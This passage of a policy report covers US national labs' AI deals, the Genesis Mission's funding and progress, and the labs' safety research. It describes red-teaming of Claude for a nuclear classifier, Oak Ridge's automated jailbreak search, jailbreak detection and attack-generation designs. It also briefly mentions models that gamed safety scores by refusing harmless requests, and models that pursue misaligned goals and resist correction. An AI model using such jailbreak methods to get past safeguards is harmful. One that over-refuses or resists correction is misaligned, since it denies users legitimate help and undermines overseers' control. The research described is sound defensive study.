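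### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their deal on January 30, 2025. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", a type that reasons at length before answering, on Venado. The machine would then move to a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

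Seven months later, on August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to the classified network and was running o3. OpenAI had released o3 in April and its successor, GPT-5, on August 7, so the weapons labs' model was already a generation behind. When OpenAI described the project that December, it mentioned only "advanced reasoning models," so it is unclear whether the labs had a newer one by then.

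The move also narrowed the range of work the deal could support. In January, OpenAI had listed uses ranging from treating disease to protecting the power grid and studying high-energy physics. On the classified network, Los Alamos planned to use Venado for national security research, such as how plutonium ages inside warheads and how to guard against biological threats. The lab said this had always been the plan for the machine. But most scientists at the other 14 labs cannot use a model there, so they got nothing from the installation itself.

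OpenAI kept some say over how the weapons labs use its model. For nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. OpenAI can't monitor an isolated machine remotely, so the review depends on those researchers and what the lab shows them. Neither side said whether a reviewer's objection could stop a project. That question became more pressing a year later, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether a developer may restrict the military's use of its model.

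Holding a model's weights also allows research that a subscription doesn't, such as retraining the model on new data or doing interpretability research on it. Both organizations described scientists using the model, but neither mentioned permission to modify it or study its internals. OpenAI may have installed it in a form that lets staff query it but not access the weights. If so, Los Alamos must guard the weights without getting the main scientific benefit of having them.

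### Trials and subscriptions

At the AI Jam in February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine labs tested frontier models on problems from their own fields and judged the answers, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Their written feedback went toward improving future models. Developers pay a lot for expert graders, so the companies probably got at least as much out of the event as the scientists did. The event assessed the models' usefulness rather than their dangers, so it falls under using models on the hosting scale.

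Livermore went furthest as a customer. It ran a pilot with Claude, and in March 2025 about 3,200 scientists and operations staff tried the model at a lab event. In July the lab opened it to everyone who works there. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* lists uses including fusion experiments, 3D printing, computational biology, and work for the Livermore center that predicts how a radioactive or chemical release will spread through the air.

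Anthropic also wrote that teams could share insights across projects "potentially spanning classified and unclassified" work, but in practice the limits were much tighter. Federal agencies use a security review called FedRAMP for cloud services, and its "High" rating covers the most sensitive unclassified data. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that Livermore was still waiting for a version of Claude with that rating. A warhead designer could therefore use Claude to fix ordinary code or draft a report, but not to analyze a secret design.

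Claude was also available at Lawrence Berkeley, a science lab, by February 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

There is little evidence of what scientists have done with what the agreements provided. Livermore and Anthropic announced how many people could use Claude, not how many did. Los Alamos reported in January 2025 that the national labs regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications" and repeated the phrase in August, which is too vague to show whether use grew. Neither the companies nor the labs gave a figure in these announcements for time saved, experiments improved or discoveries made. The labs run enough projects to test the models' effect fairly by comparing similar projects with and without a model.

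### The December 2025 memoranda

On December 18, 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations "interested in collaborating" on the Genesis Mission, including the developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with cloud companies and chipmakers. Each organization had either answered a public request for information or already had a related project with the department or a lab, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). That is a low bar, and although some of the 24 had worked with the labs for years, others may only have sent in a response.

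OpenAI explained its memorandum more precisely than the department did. The two sides would share information and coordinate, and could then "discuss and develop potential follow-on agreements" for particular projects. OpenAI gave fusion energy as an example, since the labs have facilities, modeling tools and data that the company lacks. The memorandum itself included no software purchase or transfer of model weights, so it has no place on the hosting scale without a later agreement.

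Anthropic called its arrangement a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 labs, but it too was describing what it hoped to do. It "seeks to provide" researchers with Claude and a team of its engineers, and it referred to "potential future arrangements." The engineers would build AI agents for the department's main problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments so that the model could help run experiments. A lab that came to depend on such tools would find it harder to change suppliers. The department seems to have anticipated this, since it wants anything made for Genesis to be "architecture-agnostic," meaning not dependent on one vendor's technology.

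### The Consortium and its $800 million

The department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026, to turn general interest into projects. TechWerx, which the nonprofit RTI International runs for the department, administers it. The Consortium matches companies with labs, publicizes funding opportunities and helps put agreements in place. It also planned member working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). By July its members were all 17 labs, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations.

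That month the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million in support. The department described the support as:

- computing time and credits
- access to AI models
- cloud infrastructure
- scientific expertise
- research partnerships
- direct funding

It did not announce how much of the total fell under each heading or how many years it covered. The only contribution with a stated value was Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, the American Institute of Physics reported in *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Companies bill for use of a model by the token, a small chunk of text.

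A credit from Google is worth less to a lab than the same amount in cash, because the lab can spend it only with Google. If Google valued its tokens at list price, the gift cost the company less than $40 million. Scientists who use the credits may become paying customers when the credits run out. The credits still help, because a researcher with no time on a lab supercomputer can start work at once.

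Even if the $800 million were cash, it would be a small sum for frontier AI, about a ninth of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. It could pay for many specialized models for chemistry or materials science, which is what Genesis is for, but not for a program of frontier training.

Cloud credits also work against hosting, in a sense, because they move a lab's work to a company's data center and leave less of the computing on government machines.

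### Whether the Pentagon quarrel reached the labs

The blacklisting of Anthropic on February 27, 2026, applied to the Energy Department because Trump's order went to every federal agency. Hegseth's separate ban, which covered military contractors, could also have affected labs such as Sandia, which does a lot of work for the Pentagon. The scope of the orders seemed unclear in the first days. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) described compliance staff at research organizations freezing new uses of Claude and looking at other models while they tried to work out what the rules covered.

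The Energy Department moved more cautiously than the Treasury, which announced that it was cutting ties with Anthropic. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on March 6 that an NNSA spokesperson said only that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses." The review presumably included a tool the NNSA had built with Anthropic to spot dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic sued on March 9, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists the Energy Department and Secretary Wright among the defendants.

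A federal judge temporarily blocked the president's order and the Pentagon's designation on March 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*, and struck down the designation on August 27. Anthropic has a second suit over a designation under a different law, which concerns the Pentagon's own systems. So the legal threat to Claude at the labs was strongest for about four weeks. None of these accounts establishes whether Livermore's staff lost access during that time.

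In April an administration official claimed that the Energy Department wanted Anthropic's tools because it worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). But by June the department listed more than 60 Genesis partners, and Anthropic was the only one of the 24 organizations that signed memoranda in December missing from the list. The department gave no reason. The quarrel is the obvious explanation, though the memorandum may also have lapsed or been under renegotiation.

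The episode is a good, though limited, argument for labs to hold model weights. Either Anthropic or Washington could cut off Livermore's subscription. OpenAI can't remotely switch off the copy on Venado, so Los Alamos has some protection if the company changes its mind, but a president could still order the lab to stop using the model.

### Customers, with one exception

Judging by these agreements, the labs are mainly customers and research partners of the AI companies. Venado is the exception. There, the parties had to arrange for a developer to provide its weights, a classified machine to run them on, and company staff with clearances, all of which any larger project would also need. This took about seven months for one model. A government that wanted the labs to hold other developers' models would have this precedent to build on.

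But in the 18 months after the Venado deal, no other developer announced that it had put its weights on a lab's machine. The labs' agreements in that period were a subscription, memoranda and a consortium. The Pentagon moved faster. Anthropic stated in its complaint that Claude was already on the Defense Department's classified systems, and two months later the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies. If the government wanted custody of frontier models, the labs could cite the Venado deal as a precedent, but the Pentagon would have more suppliers.

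None of the agreements moves the labs toward training a frontier model. A developer can let thousands of scientists use its model, and can hand over a copy, without revealing its training data, its code or the results of its failed experiments. The clearest sign of a change would be a cooperative research agreement under which a developer's engineers and lab staff trained a large general model together on a lab's computers. A smaller but still important step would be a contract requiring a developer to deliver each new model to the weapons labs on release, so that the labs no longer had to negotiate for a copy.

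## What the Genesis Mission orders, funds and has delivered

The Genesis Mission is a program for using AI in science. The order that created it does not direct the labs to build a general frontier model, and it gives the government no control over AI companies. In the program's first year, the department chose 297 research projects, started up one new supercomputer and showed an early part of the shared computing system at the center of the plan. Congress has not yet given the program its own regular budget.

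### The order of November 24, 2025

President Trump's Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to speed up "the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery." Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition."

Energy Secretary Wright and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, share the lead. Wright carries out the program and may delegate its daily management to a political appointee, currently Gil. Kratsios provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across the government. Gil can therefore run the department's part of the program, but he can't order NASA or the Pentagon to join.

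The order gave the energy secretary six deadlines.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify the computing, storage and networks available, including those of companies |
| March 24 (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
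| July 22 (240 days) | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
| August 21 (270 days) | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the Platform on at least one challenge |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president, and do so every year afterwards |

These deadlines are less firm than they look. The order depends on Congress providing the money, and its last section rules out lawsuits to enforce it. Trump also did not require the department to publish the results, so outsiders can check only some of them. When the first deadlines were close, an official promised results "on an ongoing basis," according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

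The security clauses mostly require the secretary to write rules. The Platform must meet federal standards for classified information, cybersecurity and the supply chain. Outside partners using its data, models or computers must follow "uniform and stringent" access rules, and the secretary must set "the highest standards of vetting" for users. Those clauses would be a reasonable start for a project that held model weights, but they don't specify a clearance, an isolated network or a level of protection.

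The word "safety" does not appear in the order. LawAI, which publishes legal commentary on AI, saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of research that people could use for harm as well as good, since the order connects AI and large datasets to automated laboratories. In December 2025, members of Congress asked Gil about AI agents acting without limits and adversaries reverse-engineering the program's models. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reported that Gil promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating," but said the one way he could see the program failing was by moving too slowly.

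Trump also gave the department no new power over AI companies, which join by agreement. The secretary must prepare standard contracts and settle who owns any inventions. The order lists cooperative research and development agreements first among the types of contract, so the department already has instructions to use them, but none of its announced deals with AI companies is one.

### What the Platform should contain

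The order requires the department to build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six parts. Each part had produced some visible results by November 2026.

| Part of the Platform | Progress |
|---|---|
| Computing, from lab supercomputers and secure clouds | Lux is running at Oak Ridge, and the labs are building a shared American Science Cloud |
| AI agents and other software for automating research | The department has released a public toolkit for building and testing such systems |
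| Tools for prediction, simulation and design | SLAC uses a "digital twin," a fast computer model of its particle accelerator |
| Foundation models for particular sciences | Brookhaven has one for nuclear and particle physics, and a broader science model is in development |
| Secure access to data | Partners have a single sign-on, but much of the data is not ready for AI |
| Robotic laboratories and manufacturing | Pacific Northwest has a largely automated laboratory for experiments on microbes |

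The first part matters most for frontier AI because the computing must be able to support "large-scale model training." Someone seeking permission to train a frontier model at a lab could start with that phrase. But the foundation models on the list, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, are "domain-specific," meaning that each covers a field such as chemistry or fusion. One trained on accelerator data won't write software or plan a military operation. Trump's order doesn't forbid a general model, and the labs' shortage of chips and money is a much bigger obstacle than the wording.

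In February, Gil told Brookhaven's staff that the labs didn't have enough computing for the program, and he called the gap between what scientists could use and what they had "massive," according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. He wants to use scarce computing on problems with "good data scaling laws," where a model keeps improving as it gets larger and trains on more data. Brookhaven's physics model appeared to scale this way. Its researchers had 300 petabytes of collision data that no AI company has.

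### Whether the Platform met its deadline

The department had a login system for the Platform by the August deadline, but there is little evidence that scientists could do much after logging in. Around the time it announced its first projects in July, the department demonstrated a single sign-on, which lets someone at any partner lab or company reach Genesis resources with one account. Gina Tourassi, who runs computing at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that her colleagues had spent several months on the technical and administrative work, which is plausible because different contractors run the labs. The order called for a demonstration on one of the national challenges, and a login system alone would not meet that requirement.

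Brookhaven may have had a better candidate. In February, its interim director, John Hill, expected to have a prototype of the full Platform within a few months, using data from the lab's particle accelerators. But Gil's Department of Energy newsletter at the start of September, about two weeks after the deadline, described progress at several labs and did not announce that the Platform had begun operating. Later that month, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the program's main web page, still said the program "is building" the Platform.

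The research teams were only starting to connect their work to the Platform in the autumn. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026) advertised a three-day hackathon in mid-October that would give each team "a strong starting point" for moving its work there. More than 450 people came, according to the Department of Energy. Trump required only that the department seek to demonstrate a first version, and it can fairly claim to have done so. If he had required scientists to be regularly using the Platform on a national challenge by August 21, the department would probably have missed the deadline.

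The first yearly report was due on November 24, 2026. It goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director, and it does not have to be published. On the due date, the Department of Energy released a fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Its headline figures are 297 projects at 369 institutions, 33 national challenges, 20 participating agencies, $2.5 billion in company pledges of computing and AI tools, and one supercomputer. The yearly report has to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies," which would be a much better guide to whether the program is working.

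### Where the money came from

Trump's order committed no money. The program's only special funding came from the budget law he had signed the previous July, Public Law 119-21. Section 50404 gave the department $150 million to have the labs work with industry to clean and organize the department's scientific data so that AI models could learn from it, and to start work on "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. The law also gave the NNSA $115 million to use AI to speed up its work.

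In section 50404, Congress funded a small program for "self-improving" scientific models, which might improve by choosing their next experiment and learning from the result. Most of the $150 million was for preparing data, according to Zhang (2025) in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, and the largest known effort to build such models has $30 million. In AI safety, "self-improving" usually has a more alarming meaning, a system that designs more capable successors, which then do the same. Section 50404 did not fund anything of that kind, but the program deserves watching because a lab that learned to build self-improving models well in chemistry might try it on AI research.

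The $30 million went to Argonne for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, as part of $320 million in awards that the department announced in December 2025. Four labs shared another $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will store AI models and data and distribute them to researchers. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission* page calls this cloud the foundation of the Platform. Another 37 awards paid for teams to curate data and build models in particular sciences, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. Zhang noticed that the department had opened some of these competitions in 2024, well before the Genesis Mission existed. At least part of the $320 million was therefore for existing work under a new name.

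The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) listed 26 challenges on February 12, and other agencies have since raised the number to 33. In March the department offered $293 million in a new round of funding for projects on 21 of them. It received more than 5,000 applications in six weeks. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said this was about two and a half times the department's previous record.

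In July the department selected 278 of them, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national labs 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Selection only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw an offer. The largest project would get $60 million over three years to use AI in designing, building and running nuclear plants. If the $293 million had to cover all 278 projects, the other 277 would average about $840,000 each.

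Most of these are Phase I projects, which test whether an approach deserves more funding. In October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, for teams with results to build on. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes their aims. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of its demonstration fusion machine. Fermilab will use AI to design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. Success in these projects would not necessarily bring a lab closer to training a model that could compete with Claude or GPT.

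### What the program has produced

The first results are promising but hard to credit to the program. In June the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle. Its engineers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, and went from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. Because they used all three, it is difficult to tell how much of the saving in time and money came from AI.

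Gil's September newsletter gives two more examples. At SLAC, AI has made the accelerator's digital twin more than a million times faster at predicting what the beam will do, so staff can adjust the beam for a new experiment much sooner. At Brookhaven, AI helped scientists find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare-earth element. Extracting such metals now takes more than 500 chemical steps, and the lab hopes to reduce that to fewer than five. The molecules are still far from a working extraction process. Research like this usually takes more than a year, so some of it probably began before the order.

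The department's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order does not set this target, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Gil suggested four measures to Congress in December: the labs' computing capacity, the size and quality of their datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These are sensible things to track, but they measure the tools, and a lab could score well on all four without making more discoveries.

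In June Gil added another measure, the creation of frontier models tailored to science, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, the program's first attempt at a broad science model. Arcee AI, an American company, is leading its development, and lab scientists are supplying scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Anyone will be able to download the weights, so the government will not need to guard them.

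Gil told Congress in December that some Genesis models would be classified and that the department would protect them as it protects sensitive data. The program will therefore probably give the weapons labs practice in guarding the weights of models they build themselves, though these are specialized models that a foreign spy agency might want less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's best.

### The $5 billion and the 2027 budget

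Around 15 federal agencies had together committed "over $5 billion" to the Genesis Mission by July, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). This is the largest funding figure for the program. Congress has not appropriated any such sum for Genesis, so much of it presumably comes from budgets the agencies already had.

Even if all of the $5 billion were new and the agencies spent it in a single year, it would be a modest amount by the standards of frontier AI. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing for its own models in 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the agencies' money has to cover everything from nuclear plants to health research. On the day the $5 billion was announced, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed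 scientific research*).

Congress has been less willing than the White House to fund the department's share. The president's 2027 budget did not directly request money for the Genesis Mission, but it asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected that request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft from November would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Until lawmakers agree, the labs are running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026.

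Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was keeping the program from having the effect it should. He calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor," and annual budgets are a poor fit for a program that long. A Phase I team that succeeds will need a bigger grant from a later budget, and the department can't promise it one. The same uncertainty would be far worse for a frontier training program, which must order chips and power years ahead. Company pledges can fill some of the gap, but companies can stop contributing.

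### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Critics have accused Gil's office of paying for Genesis with money meant for other science. Gil "pushed back" on reports of this in a November interview, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The dispute arose because of where the money came from. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that most of the funding came from the department's regular appropriations or from money that labs set aside for their researchers' own ideas. The totals are consistent with this finding. The December awards and the March call add up to $613 million, and the 2025 budget law provided at most $265 million of that, so at least $348 million must come from elsewhere. That is under 5 percent of one year's budget for the Office of Science, though the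 awards may draw on several years' money.

Whether this counts as diversion depends on what the department would otherwise have funded. It does if a new AI project displaced a physics grant, even if the AI project is also in physics, but not if a project that applied in 2024 won in 2025 under the Genesis name. Showing how often such displacement happened would require comparing the Office of Science's grants in each field before and after the program began. Gil's complaint about being short of money doesn't settle the question, because an underfunded program can still take money from other programs.

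At the December hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, was enthusiastic about Genesis but warned that cuts to the department would damage the program. She pointed to a proposed 7 percent cut to the Office of Science for 2026, billions of dollars in canceled grants, and the firing of "world-class scientists." The 2027 request would cut the ten science labs again, by about $1 billion. Those labs have much of the data and many of the people Genesis needs, so the administration is asking them to do more with AI while proposing to give them less money overall.

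Gil is asking Congress for more support. He told Wilkinson that the program "cannot be successful to the scale of ambition we want" unless Congress adopts it as its own. In June he told Axios that he also wants a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission permanent. A later president could revoke Trump's order without Congress. Congress could use the same law to decide whether the department may train general-purpose models on the Platform, which the order leaves open.

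## The safety and alignment work the labs already do

The labs do substantial work on whether AI models could help someone build a weapon, and a growing amount on how attackers could manipulate models. They seem to have published almost nothing on whether a model might deceive its developers or pursue goals of its own, which is the central problem in alignment research. People use "AI safety" for all of this, so it is true that the labs already do AI safety work, but an alignment researcher can't learn much from that description.

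### Nuclear testing and the Anthropic classifier

An AI company can't easily find out whether its own model gives dangerous answers about nuclear weapons. If a tester asks Claude how to make a warhead smaller and gets a long, confident reply, the reply might save a bomb-maker years of work, or it might be nonsense. A university physicist could catch gross errors, because much of the basic physics is public, but checking the details takes knowledge of real warheads, which is Restricted Data. A weapons designer with a Q clearance could check them but couldn't tell the company which parts were correct, because confirming a correct guess can itself reveal a secret.

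Anthropic and the NNSA found a partial way around this. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude (attacking it as an adversary would) in a secure environment. The two then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. It came out in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

The NNSA first wrote a list of signs that separate talk about building weapons from talk about reactors, medicine or policy. It kept the list's classification level low enough to share with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into the classifier and tested it on invented conversations, because the company wouldn't share its users' chats and the NNSA couldn't share classified ones. They wrote more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning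 AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then have included about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier would have missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

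Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless nuclear conversations would still classify 80 of them correctly about one time in eleven. In real use, almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is a student, a journalist or a curious person. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were harmful, a 3 percent error rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every harmful one.

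The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic ran the flagged conversations through a second tool that summarizes several of them together, and the extra context showed that they were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That result is encouraging, but the red-teamers were using deliberately alarming prompts. Someone who split a bomb project into ordinary engineering questions would be a harder test.

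These scores are for the classifier. The NNSA's findings about Claude itself aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much danger there was to prevent. Still, the method is an achievement because it let Anthropic benefit somewhat from secret knowledge without seeing it. Anthropic also offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### Biology and chemistry

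The labs have less of an advantage in biology because so much of the dangerous knowledge is public, but amateurs usually lack the practical skill to use it. Los Alamos and OpenAI therefore set out to measure "uplift," the extra ability a person gets from using AI, by testing people in a working laboratory.

Los Alamos National Laboratory first announced that it would test GPT-4o, with voice and vision, on experts. In early trials, volunteers found the voice and video distracting, and the model repeatedly told them to press red buttons that their machines didn't have. The team switched to o1, a text-based reasoning model, and to ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology lab.

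*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to two groups. Each volunteer had to insert a gene into *E. coli* bacteria, grow them and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try a second time. The researchers chose it as a harmless stand-in for skills a bioterrorist might need.

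| Result | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Tests confirmed proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

This is very weak evidence that o1 helped. Four people finished on the first attempt, and if o1 had made no difference, at least three of them would still have been in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, and experts helped volunteers who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their results "consistent with" uplift and acknowledge that they had too few people to show it. The lab's own publicity five months earlier was less careful. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors."

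The paper is more useful as a guide to running such studies. The researchers recommend splitting a task into stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that observers can see where the AI helps or misleads. They also concede that nobody can run a months-long laboratory trial for every new model. OpenAI had already replaced o1 twice by the time the paper appeared. They suggest instead running one large trial, finding the steps where AI makes a difference, and turning those steps into a quick test for later models.

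Active Site, a research group outside the labs, has since run a much larger trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work and let half of them use the best AI models of mid-2025. According to its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, AI gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core tasks needed to make a virus from scratch, though the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps. Los Alamos could have run a trial that size if someone had paid for it. The lab paid for its ten-person study from its own research fund.

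CAISI, which the Commerce Department recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked under a cooperative research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models. Their benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 leading models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognized a question as risky.

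### The TRAINS task force

The formal link between the labs and CAISI is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2024 under the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The Energy Department and ten of its labs joined, as did the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members agreed to develop tests, attack models and write risk assessments together. NIST, the Commerce Department standards institute that houses CAISI, reports in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024) confirms that it is one of the ten labs.

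CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The weapons labs are an obvious choice to help with this, but how much they do is hard to judge from outside. It got harder in June, when the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Miller (2026), *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*). There may be good security reasons for the order, but it means the public can't tell from the published record whether the labs are doing excellent work or very little.

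The most urgent testing, of models' hacking skills, has gone outside the labs. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of these skills, and the White House finished the voluntary framework for them by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The labs' role is therefore most secure in testing models for nuclear risks.

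### Research on attacks and defenses

The Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory is the labs' most visible group for protecting AI from attackers. According to the lab's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, CAISER's staff study how an enemy could fool the AI in drones, satellite image analysis, cyber defense and the monitoring of nuclear activity abroad. They look at the model and the hardware, software, data and people around it.

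In March 2026 the center introduced Photon, a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. The researchers adapted a tool that finds the best settings for training a neural network so that it finds the best settings for an attack. Photon starts with attacks from published research, varies the ones that work, and also tries new approaches. Many copies run at once and share results. On the Frontier supercomputer it can try 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, and it kept 1,920 GPUs busy more than 95 percent of the time.

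Those speeds are impressive, but Oak Ridge did not announce which models it attacked or how often the attacks worked. Access may also be a limit. To test a model at 60,000 prompts an hour, the lab needs either its own copy or a developer willing to accept that many hostile prompts. Any lab can download an open-weight model, but testing the strongest commercial models would require their developers' cooperation.

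Another Oak Ridge scientist, O. Kotevska, co-wrote *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks as they arrive. Earlier detectors were slow or gave inconsistent results. According to the Department of Energy's summary, the new method looks for warning signs in the model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token. It rates each prompt for both how malicious and how harmless it looks, which makes the verdict more robust. The field is crowded, and university groups also produce work of this kind.

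Argonne's work is at an earlier stage. Its researchers worry that a cleverly written input could make AI systems that do science produce false findings or unsafe advice. They propose using five AI agents to write a security test for such systems. One coordinates the work with human experts, another supplies the scientific content, a third writes attacks, a fourth checks that the attacks are plausible, and the last removes duplicates and tries the remaining attacks on several models. They split the work because the jobs of expert, attacker and judge conflict when one model does all three. They also designed three layers of defense. According to Argonne's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, the team was still building a prototype when it presented the idea in June 2026, so there are no results yet. The subject will matter more if the Genesis Mission connects AI agents to robotic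 laboratories.

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took part in TrustLLM, a 2024 project that tested language models for safety, fairness and other qualities. The lab reported that none of the models was truly trustworthy by the project's measures. Some earned their high safety scores partly by treating harmless requests as dangerous. Those models are long out of date, but developers still struggle to make models safe without making them refuse harmless requests.

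Other labs have smaller or less visible efforts. Sandia describes "trusted AI" as one of its research areas. In September 2026 it held a workshop with Idaho National Laboratory on applying formal methods to AI (GovEvents' *Sandia National Laboratories*). These methods use mathematical proofs to show that a system meets its specification. Los Alamos has a National Security AI Office, and one of its staff helped run the biology study.

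### Alignment research in the narrow sense

Security research mostly assumes that the danger comes from an outsider, but alignment researchers also worry about the model itself. During training, a model may learn a goal that differs from the one its developers intended, for instance by finding a way to earn rewards without doing the task. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the difference may not show until the model is in real use and the two goals require different actions (CNAS 2026). A misaligned system may work steadily toward the wrong goal and resist correction, whereas an unreliable one makes scattered mistakes.

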